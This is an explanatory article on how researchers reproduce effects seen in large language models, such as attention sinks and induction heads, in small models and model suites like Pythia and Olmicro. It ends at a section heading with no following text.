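# Discovering phenomena in large neural networks and explaining them in small ones

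## The method and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that use billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training on text sets these numbers through repeated small corrections. Networks of this size regularly show effects that nobody designed. One way to explain such an effect is to reproduce it in a much smaller network, vary the possible causes one at a time, and then test the explanation in a large network.

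The attention sink is an example. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted language models to run on endless text. To save memory, they had Meta's Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, keep only the latest 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a book. Its predictions became very poor, with a perplexity of 5,158. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40, and when they replaced those four with line breaks, it was 5.60, so the content of the opening tokens hardly mattered. They then looked at the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, and found that most layers direct a large share of it to the start of the text, whichever tokens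 are there.

An observation like this becomes a *phenomenon*, an effect that calls for an explanation, once researchers can measure it and find it again. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) supplied a measure. Each layer of a model contains many attention heads working in parallel, and a head counts as having a sink if on average it gives the first token more than 0.3 of its attention. Gu, Pang and colleagues acknowledge that no principle fixes the threshold at 0.3. They could not repeat Llama's training, so they trained models of the same design with about 60 million parameters, and sinks appeared in these too. This *small-model reproduction* allowed them to run *training ablations*, in which one trains the same model again with a single ingredient changed. The sink remained when they changed how the model encodes word order. It almost disappeared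 when they dropped the requirement that each head's attention weights add up to one. Xiao and colleagues had already suspected that this requirement was the cause.

The last step is the *check in the large model*. Gu and colleagues worked with models of up to one billion parameters. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, later trained 15-billion-parameter models with a gate that can mute a head's output, and the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. Ideally, researchers would predict a result for the original network and then obtain it. This test was looser, because Qiu and colleagues trained new models and mainly wanted better performance. The result still fits the diagnosis, because training no longer has to find a harmless token for a head's surplus attention if a gate can mute the head.

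### What a transformer computes

Llama 2 and almost every other large language model are *transformers*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the dimensions of two recent ones, whose weights anyone can download. In the larger, gpt-oss-120b, a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 201,088 entries. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,880 numbers, and from these vectors it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training lowers the loss

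$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that the text really contains. After each batch of text, the training program moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

A token's vector passes through a stack of layers between input and output, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120b. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. This running sum is called the *residual stream*, and each of its 2,880 entries is a channel. Whatever an early layer adds to a channel stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

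Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. A head multiplies the vector of token $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The match between this query and the key of a token $j$, at or before position $i$, determines how much of token $j$'s value flows to token $i$:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

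Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $o_i$ is the head's output. The formula for $a_{ij}$ is the *softmax*. Its weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head's total attention is fixed. If only three tokens are available and all score −5, a bad match, each still gets a third of the attention, because only the differences between scores matter. Adding 1 to the denominator would reduce their combined share to about 2 per cent. OpenAI built a version of this into the gpt-oss models, where a learned term in each head's denominator lets the head attend to nothing.

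The feed-forward part processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to the resulting numbers (the activations of its neurons), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the width of the residual stream. Most of the weights are in this part, including 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion in gpt-oss-120b. That model splits the feed-forward part of each layer into 128 alternative blocks, or experts, and uses four of them for each token.

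Before either part reads the stream, a normalisation step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each channel by a learned constant. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also shrinks the other entries when one is very large, which matters for several phenomena. If one channel of 2,880 holds the value 1,000 and the rest hold values near 1, division shrinks the rest to about 0.05, so two quite different tokens with the same giant entry come out almost alike. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), attention sinks form when an early feed-forward block writes the giant value, the residual stream preserves it, normalisation turns the vector into a nearly constant one, and some heads then single that vector out.

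Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, trillions of tokens in the case of gpt-oss. *Fine-tuning* continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions. (Companies call their own, more elaborate version post-training.) An effect that arises in pretraining takes far more computation to study than an effect of fine-tuning, which can be studied by rerunning only the short second stage. Gu and colleagues found sinks in about 99 per cent of the heads of Llama 3 8B both before and after its conversion into a chat model, so anyone who wants to vary the cause of sinks has to pretrain again.

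### Why researchers seldom isolate a cause at full size

Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, the rental price assumed by the research group Epoch AI, one run costs about $4 million, and thirty runs with one change each would cost about $125 million. Training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was far more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, though these figures are quite uncertain because xAI's public statements are vague. Thirty such runs would cost nearly $15 billion. By comparison, Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

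Gu and colleagues trained 60-million-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens each (a set of 5 billion, read about four times). By the usual rule of thumb of six calculations per parameter per token, one run takes about 7 × 10¹⁸ calculations. Epoch AI gives around 10²⁶ for a recent frontier model, which is roughly ten million times more. Because their runs were so small, Gu and colleagues could try eight strengths of weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) and six ways of handling word order, and then move on to the data and the attention formula.

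AI companies run small experiments for the same reason. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that the final runs behind released models took 10 to 23 per cent of research computing budgets at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Part of the rest pays for experiments at various scales to find out which ideas work before the company commits to a final run.

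Even thirty runs might be too few, because two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can turn out differently. Researchers have to repeat a comparison to separate the effect of a change from this variation. Naomi Saphra of Harvard's Kempner Institute says in a September 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, that companies rarely give researchers access even to a model's *checkpoints*, the copies of its weights saved during training, and that researchers get to see more than one run of a large model even more rarely.

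### Retraining without a part and switching a part off

Experiments on a finished model take much less compute, and researchers routinely run them on full-size models. They set a neuron, a head or a group of weights to zero and see what changes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) applies this method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Zeroing a single bias term, a learned constant used in computing queries, drastically weakens the sink. This is good evidence about how GPT-2 produces its sink but poor evidence about why training gives rise to sinks, because the small Llama-style models of Gu and colleagues develop sinks even though they compute queries without such a term.

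A training ablation lets the network organise itself differently, so the result can be completely different from that of ablating a finished model. Removing the opening tokens from memory ruins a finished Llama 2's predictions, but a model trained differently can do without them. Xiao and colleagues pretrained models of 160 million parameters, one of them with an extra learnable token at the start of every training text. With that token in memory, the model reached a perplexity of 18.01 on a long book without needing the book's own opening tokens. An ordinary model trained alongside it needed two opening tokens to reach 18.05. Removing the extra token from the finished model raised its perplexity to 1,235, even though the ordinary model had reached almost the same perplexity without ever having that token.

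Saphra gives an example from image recognition where the two kinds of experiment would mislead in opposite directions. Some networks contain neurons that respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. These neurons seem to be what a classifier needs, but performance improved when researchers prevented them from forming during training. Saphra adds that switching off a neuron after training may also hurt performance simply because so much of the network interacts with it.

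### Three kinds of small model

Researchers use "small" for networks that have little in common. In the methodological essay *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026), Liu classifies the network and the data separately as simple or complex, and calls every combination a toy model except a complex network on complex data. These combinations differ greatly in what one can learn from them, so it is more useful to keep "toy model" for the simplest cases.

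A *smaller model of the same design* has fewer layers and narrower vectors but trains on the same kind of text in the same way. The 60-million-parameter copies of Llama are examples. Because the architecture, data and training recipe stay the same, a result carries over to the large model with few extra assumptions. However, some effects depend on size. When Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, tried a gate like that of Qiu and colleagues in models of about one million parameters, the published effect did not appear. These smaller models are also still far too complicated for anyone to derive their behaviour on paper, so researchers can find out which ingredient matters and remain unsure why.

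A *small transformer on designed data* keeps attention, the residual stream and the usual training, but replaces natural text with sequences that the experimenter generates by a known rule, such as invented facts about invented people. The experimenter can then adjust the properties of the data, for example by making a pattern rarer or longer, and see at what point the effect appears. Designed data lacks the complexity of real language, where many regularities compete for the same weights, and the experiment is only as good as the guess about which property of language to imitate.

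A *toy model* in the narrow sense usually drops the transformer architecture as well. It may have one or two layers and artificial inputs, which make it simple enough to analyse completely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deep linear networks, which stack matrix multiplications with no nonlinear function in between, and compares such solvable cases to the hydrogen atom in physics. For these models, a formula can give the conditions under which an effect appears and how fast it grows. But they leave out almost everything else about a language model, so a similar-looking effect in the large network may have a different cause.

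Liu responds to that worry by connecting the large network to the small one in small steps, changing one feature of the network or the data at a time. One of Liu's students had noticed a curious effect in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, trained on a standard collection of small photographs. The effect also appeared in a very simple network trained on points in a plane, but the quantity the student used to track it there did not transfer to the image generator. Liu suggested going back to a full image network and cutting the data to ten pictures, one for each class in the collection.

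### The opposite order

Researchers can also start with simple cases. Liu recommends first studying simple networks on simple data and cataloguing what happens as they train, then moving to complex networks, and finally to real data. Such a catalogue would include *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get new examples right. Simon and colleagues argue for starting with solvable cases because, although researchers can record every weight and every correction during training, the number of interacting parts makes networks hard to understand. A researcher who works in this order may fully explain an effect before anyone knows whether large models show it.

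Researchers disagree about whether starting from a large model or a small one yields more, partly because they disagree about whether to count effects explained or remedies that work in the models people use. Someone who starts from a large model knows that the effect is real there but may never reproduce it in a small one. Researchers who start from a toy model don't know whether they will find the effect in a large one.

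## Families of models that differ only in size and training time

A *model suite* is a family of language models that one group has trained in the same way at several sizes and released with checkpoints from throughout training. Most researchers cannot afford to train such a family themselves, but they can download one and use it to follow an effect from large models down to small ones and to find out when in training the effect appears.

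Comparing models of different sizes reveals little about the effect of size if the models also differ in other ways. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters shows an effect and another company's 1-billion-parameter model does not. Size could be the reason, but so could the training text, its order, the architecture or the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) surveyed the suites of the time in *Pythia* and found none that held these things fixed and had enough checkpoints. Meta's OPT offered as few as two checkpoints for some models, and BLOOM offered eight.

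EleutherAI, a research group that works in the open, trained its own family of models, Pythia, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each model trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order, with about 2.1 million tokens per step for 143,000 steps. The group saved every model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps, which makes 154 checkpoints per model. Because the order of the data is public, anyone can look up which text a model had already processed at a given checkpoint.

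Small models usually train on smaller batches of text, but Biderman and colleagues used the same large batch at every size to keep the recipe constant, and saw no harm from it. The learning rate still varies with size, falling from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the largest. Depth also varies, but it does not rise steadily. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has only 16, so an effect that depends on depth could look like an odd jump between those two sizes.

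One of the first results in "Pythia: A Suite for Analyzing Large Language Models Across Training and Scaling" needed both the range of model sizes and the checkpoints saved during training. Models did better on questions whose terms occur often in their training text, but only after step 65,000 and only if they had at least 2.8 billion parameters. An attempt to reproduce this at 410 million parameters would have found almost nothing. The paper also describes retraining the last 7 or 21 per cent of a run with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a benchmark. This training ablation took a fraction of the compute of a full run.

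### When an effect appears

Most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). With checkpoints, researchers can find out when in training a property appears, which can rule out some explanations for it. A component that develops at step 10,000 cannot have caused something that was already there at step 2,000.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely we can date a phenomenon in training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which models acquire simple skills, using one checkpoint for roughly every 20 billion tokens. In Pythia that is about 9,500 steps, so anything that appears and disappears within that interval can be missed.

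The date assigned to a development also depends on how it is measured. A model's last operation multiplies the final vector by a matrix, the readout, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model has to learn this matrix too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". When they applied the finished model's readout to the same vector, "are" scored higher, so the vector already carried the plural before the model's output reflected it. The Pythia readout changes most between about steps 512 and 1,600, a period to which researchers have dated many other developments. He, Shen and colleagues also trained three 31-million-parameter models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, the output reflected the information in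 the vector sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. They trained each model only once, but the result is a good reason to check early dates with a second measurement that bypasses the output.

### Repeated runs

The original Pythia has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with about 7,000 new checkpoints. Each new run has its own random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. EleutherAI had by then extended Pythia down to 14 million parameters, a size at which Gu and colleagues still found attention sinks.

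Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar from seed to seed, but the individual answers were not. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p-p_c}{1-p_c},$$

where $p$ is the share of questions on which two runs give the same answer and $p_c$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally popular answers, 0.5 means that two runs agree on 62.5 per cent of questions. The higher figure early on probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs begin with the same wrong default answers.

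Two of the fifty runs failed, with sudden spikes in the loss and poor final accuracy. Both were 410-million-parameter models, so a researcher with only one run at that size would have had a one-in-five chance of studying a failed run.

The course of training was much more regular. van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to extract grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal vectors, and tracked how well this worked over time. The curves for different model sizes correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. At each size, the improvement began around step 1,000, roughly when induction heads form, and was mostly complete by step 10,000. This is encouraging for using small models as stand-ins for larger ones, but the largest model here is far smaller than the 2.8 billion parameters at which the word-frequency effect began. Another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter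 models from different seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues note that the checkpoints are not public.

### A dip that the finished model conceals

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used these suites to explain an effect that is invisible at the end of training. They had models complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be Mary. They then compared the two names' logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities:

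$$\mathrm{LD}=\ell(\text{Mary})-\ell(\text{John}).$$

The model is right if this difference is positive. Pythia-160M began near 50 per cent correct, the rate expected from guessing, but had dropped to 31.7 per cent by step 2,000. It later became almost perfect. The 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models had the same dip. Meanwhile, Pythia-160M's loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the dip did not show in the training curve.

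Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in all nine PolyPythias runs they tried at 160 million parameters, with an average low of 27.7 per cent, and it persisted with new names and new sentences. They also trained their own model of that size, saving it every 50 steps around the transition. Its low came at step 2,850, so the timing shifts somewhat between runs.

To locate the cause, they overwrote the residual stream at the second "John" with its state from a sentence that had "Alice" in that place. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.20 at the low point, but lowered it from +3.79 to −0.33 in the finished model. Random vectors of the same length had nearly the same effect, so the changes came from erasing the information stored at the second "John". That information hurts the early model and helps the finished one.

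They next looked for attention heads that hurt performance at the low point. They chose the heads using one set of sentences and tested them on others by replacing each head's output with its average output on sentences without a repeated name. The logit difference improved at all three model sizes, by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38. When they changed only the name that these heads picked up at the first "John", the heads promoted the new name instead. The heads were copying a name from earlier in the sentence, which favored the repeated name.

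The finished 160-million-parameter model also contains a head that counteracts the copying. At the end of the sentence, this head puts 93 per cent of its attention on the second "John" and lowers John's score. At the low point it put less than 1 per cent there, and a thousand steps later 85 per cent. Copying therefore develops first, and for a while nothing counteracts it.

To test this explanation, Dahiya and Blondin copied the suppressing head's query, key, value and output matrices from the finished model into the same head at the low point, and changed nothing else.

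| Pythia model | Step of the low point | Logit difference there | After the transplant | Share of the gap to the finished model closed | Accuracy after the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% | 68.7% |
| 410M | 2,000 | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% | 89.3% |
| 1B | 1,000 | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% | 81.0% |

The transplant shows that what this head learns later is enough to reverse most of the early errors, and that the early model already supplies the information the head needs. Switching off the head in the finished model doesn't show either of these things. The rest of the gap must come from other parts of the network.

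Dahiya and Blondin did not repeat the whole analysis on other models, but cruder interventions gave similar results. In Pythia models of 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, removing the trace of the repetition helped early in training and hurt late in training. In two GPT-2 models that a Stanford group had trained independently, replacing the first feed-forward block's output with its output for a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference by 1.12 and 1.47 at step 1,500, and lowered it by more than 4 at the end. The suppressing head was different in each model. OLMo-1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was right 43.7 per cent of the time at an early checkpoint. Overwriting the second mention raised the logit difference by only 0.045 at that checkpoint and lowered it by 5.14 at the end. The sign reverses, but such a small early effect is weak evidence for the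 same mechanism.

The checkpoints also don't show why copying comes before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is something to suppress, or the order may depend on the training text. Dahiya and Blondin point out that deciding between these explanations would require changing the data or intervening during training.

### Newer suites and what they lack

Pythia is now an old design. Its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and cannot handle more than 2,048 tokens at once. Ai2 has released newer models that are just as open. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints (Interconnects, *Olmo 3*). Ai2 (2026) followed it in March with Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary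 of the text. Ai2 presents it as a controlled comparison with the Olmo 3 model of the same size, close to a training ablation, which is rare at this scale.

The closest successor to Pythia is Olmicro, a family of five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters with 1,707 checkpoints, described in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026). A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. The smallest takes about a day to train on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips, so a university group could retrain it with changes. However, only a fifth of Olmicro's layers use full attention, and it has no separate encoding of word order. If an attention effect is missing from Olmicro, the cause may be this architecture rather than the models' small size. Ai2 also saved most checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so Olmicro lacks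 Pythia's closely spaced checkpoints from early in training.

The suites include few checkpoints from post-training. Olmicro contains only base models, and PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026) notes that Ai2 left the post-trained versions out of its own experiments. For Olmo 3, Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists a separate model after each stage of post-training, which gives a few snapshots rather than a continuous record. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 has only seven released checkpoints, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses all of them.

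Mixture-of-experts models, the type gpt-oss belongs to, are even scarcer. Ai2's OLMoE has 244 checkpoints, according to McKay's *Ai2 and Contextual AI Release OLMoE*, but it comes in only one size, with 6.9 billion parameters, of which 1.3 billion are active at a time. All these models are small by current standards. By the rule of six calculations per parameter per token, training Pythia-12B took about 2 × 10²² calculations. The largest Olmicro took about four times as many, which is still less than a thousandth of the number for a recent frontier model.

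The amount of training per parameter also varies with model size. All Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the smallest had about 4,300 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. Long training can harm small models. In PolyPythias, accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410 million. A difference between the finished 70-million and 12-billion models may thus come from overtraining the small one. Using earlier checkpoints doesn't solve this, because the 70-million model reaches 25 tokens per parameter after about 830 steps, when its learning rate is still rising and it has learned very little.

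Ai2 instead increased the amount of training text with model size, from 423 billion tokens for the smallest Olmicro to 5.07 trillion for the largest. This keeps the ratio between roughly 1,500 and 1,900 tokens per parameter, but the largest model trained on twelve times as much text as the smallest. Separating the effects of model size and training text would require training each size several times, with a different amount of text each time.

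## In-context learning and induction heads

A capable language model given the text "bread: pain, cheese: fromage, milk:" will continue with "lait". It infers from the examples that the task is to translate into French, without any change to its weights. This is *in-context learning*. Researchers noticed it in OpenAI's GPT-2, and it became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters. Nobody designed the architecture or the training objective to produce it.

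In-context learning was discovered in large models, but its best-known explanation came from much smaller ones. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) analyzed transformers that had at most two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and that had been trained on ordinary text. They found a type of attention head that they named the *induction head*. Anthropic then looked for such heads in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

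### The circuit in a two-layer model

A transformer without feed-forward parts is simple enough that one can multiply out its matrices and read off how each token affects the prediction. A model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow which. In a one-layer model, each head adds rules about three tokens. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the head raises the probability of "mind". In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied earlier tokens into places where the training text made them plausible.

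Two layers allow a more general kind of copying. Suppose a text begins with the tokens A B, and A appears again at position $n$. If the pattern repeats, B comes next.

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it copies information about token A from position 1 into the residual stream, so the vector at position 2 contains information about both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

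In the second layer, the induction head at position $n$ computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 represents A and matches the query. The head therefore attends to position 2, where the value represents B, and its output raises the logit of B.

One layer is not enough because of the keys. Leaving out the encoding of position, and writing $e(x)$ for the vector of token $x$ and $W$ for the product of the matrices involved, the match between position $n$ and an earlier position $j$ is

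$$s_{nj}=e(x_n)^{\top}W\,e(x_j)\ \text{(one layer)},\qquad s_{nj}=e(x_n)^{\top}W\,e(x_{j-1})\ \text{(induction head)}.$$

In a one-layer model, the key at position 2 depends only on B, so it is the same whether or not A came before B. The head can learn in training that A and B often go together, but this doesn't help with a name that did not appear in training. An induction head only has to match identical tokens, so it works for any pair.

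Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary language is useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also noticed that when the current token has not appeared earlier, a head attends to the first token and does nothing. Xiao and colleagues described this behavior two years later as an attention sink.

### From two layers to 13 billion parameters

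*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size. Researchers couldn't reverse-engineer a large model the way they had small ones, so the paper defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit. Different circuits can meet this definition, and GPT-2 seems to have a second kind of induction head, which finds the position of the earlier occurrence and attends to the next position.

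They also needed a number for in-context learning, and used the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text:

$$S = L_{50}-L_{500}.$$

If the model makes good use of the text so far, later tokens are easier to predict and $S$ is large.

Olsson and colleagues tracked both measures in 34 models during training. In models with more than one layer, $S$ rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 within a short period, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the larger models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly. They got worse at "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley", a mistake that an induction head would cause.

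All this evidence is correlational, and the largest model had only 14 checkpoints. Something else that forms at the same time could be responsible, such as a general ability to combine heads in different layers.

For small models there is better evidence. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

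where $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job, so a one-layer model should now be able to learn in context. It did, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. They also switched off individual heads in finished small models. In those without feed-forward parts, almost all of $S$ came from the induction heads. With feed-forward parts the heads still clearly mattered, but their share was harder to determine.

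Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They argued instead that the training curves looked alike at all sizes, and gave examples of what induction heads in the largest model do. One head attended to corresponding words across English, French and German sentences. Another worked on lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also copied random sequences, so the same head can match literally and by meaning. But we can't tell from a few examples how much of in-context learning depends on such heads, and Olsson and colleagues called their evidence about large models correlational.

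They found that $S$ was about 0.4 after the sudden rise in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, which should have raised doubts about the measure. The large model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. GPT-3 attracted attention because it could do new tasks from a few examples, which small models do poorly. A score that hardly changes with model size probably misses much of that ability.

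### What the training data must contain

The circuit explains how a model can copy from its context, but not why training produces the circuit. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason in the data. They replaced text with Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. A 12-layer transformer received eight drawings with their labels and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In some sequences, called bursty, the ninth character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could copy its label instead.

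The researchers tested which strategy a model had learned by giving it new characters with arbitrary labels, which it could only get from the context, and familiar characters missing from the context, which it could only label from memory. More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less memorisation. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Giving characters several possible labels also favoured in-context learning. To the researchers' surprise, more variation among drawings of the same character did too. This variation hurt memorising more than it hurt copying.

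Language models can both memorise and learn in context, and Chan and colleagues found a condition under which their transformer could too. They made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the $r$-th most common proportional to $r^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, the model memorised the common characters and used the context for new ones. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never learned in context from these data.

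A much smaller network can reproduce the main effects. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) replaced the drawings with random vectors and the 12-layer transformer with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Burstiness, many classes and variation within a class again favoured in-context learning, and $\alpha=1$ again allowed both strategies. Reddy suggests that the network learns the two strategies independently and at different speeds, and that whichever reduces the loss first removes the pressure to learn the other. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) supports this with a one-layer model.

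In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, in-context learning appeared and then faded as memorisation took over. Reddy's small network didn't reproduce this fading, perhaps because larger networks continue to memorise slowly.

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers to predict sequences made from two to eight distinct symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The probabilities kept changing during training, so the models couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from the context. For the symbol after a b a c a b a, counting all the symbols gives "a" a probability of 4/7, but counting only those that followed "a" gives "b" 2/3 and "c" 1/3. The models first gave every symbol equal probability, then used the overall counts, and finally used the counts of what followed the current symbol, which is the best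 possible strategy. They implemented this last strategy with induction heads that attend to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol.

### Why it forms suddenly

Reddy's network also offers an explanation for the sudden rise. There were 32 possible labels, eight of them in the context. The network first learned to guess among those eight, which raised accuracy slowly from 1/32 towards 1/8. Accuracy then jumped just as the first head began to attend to the previous token and the second to the correct label.

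To find the cause, Reddy reduced the induction head to two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first sets how strongly a token attends to the one before it, and the second how strongly the head in the second layer responds to a match. A third number, $c$, measures how well the classifier translates a label's vector into the right answer. With $N$ examples in the context and $M$ possible labels, the loss is approximately

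$$\log\left[1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(M-N)e^{-z'}\right],$$

$$z=\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad z'=\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,c,\qquad y=b\,\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+N}.$$

If all three numbers start at zero, the loss is $\log 32\approx 3.47$. At first only $c$ can lower it. Changing $b$ has no effect while $c$ is zero, because $c$ multiplies everything that depends on $y$, and changing $a$ has no effect while $b$ is zero. So $c$ grows first and brings the loss down towards $\log 8\approx 2.08$, the loss from guessing among the labels in the context. As $c$ grows, increasing $b$ starts to lower the loss, and once $b$ has grown, increasing $a$ does too. From then on, increasing any of the three makes increases in the others more effective, and the loss drops steeply.

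On this account, if every possible label appears in every context, guessing only among the labels present gains nothing, so the slow first phase should disappear and little should drive $c$ to grow. Reddy tried this with eight labels in a minimal model of the induction head, and only two of six runs reached the in-context solution. The full two-layer network also became unreliable.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), trained small transformers on labelled images and held parts of the circuit fixed during training to find out which steps depended on others. They also attribute the sudden drop in loss to several operations that have to work together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) supplies some of the theory that Reddy's reduction lacked. It proves that, on a minimal task, training restricts a two-layer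 transformer's weights to a simple structure. In its experiments, the transformer ends up learning only three numbers in that structure, which together form an induction head.

The softmax is probably not essential to abrupt learning in general. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with no softmax in its attention to add neighbouring numbers, and the loss still plateaued before falling suddenly. During the plateau, attention was already shifting towards the right numbers. Multiplying the attention on these numbers by ten from the start shortened the plateau, and giving the network its final attention weights removed it. Gopalani and Hu also found two side effects of the plateau, repetitive output and nearly parallel internal vectors, in larger models (Pythia and OLMo) early in pretraining, though this doesn't show that slow learning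 of attention delays learning in those models.

### Predicting induction heads in ordinary text

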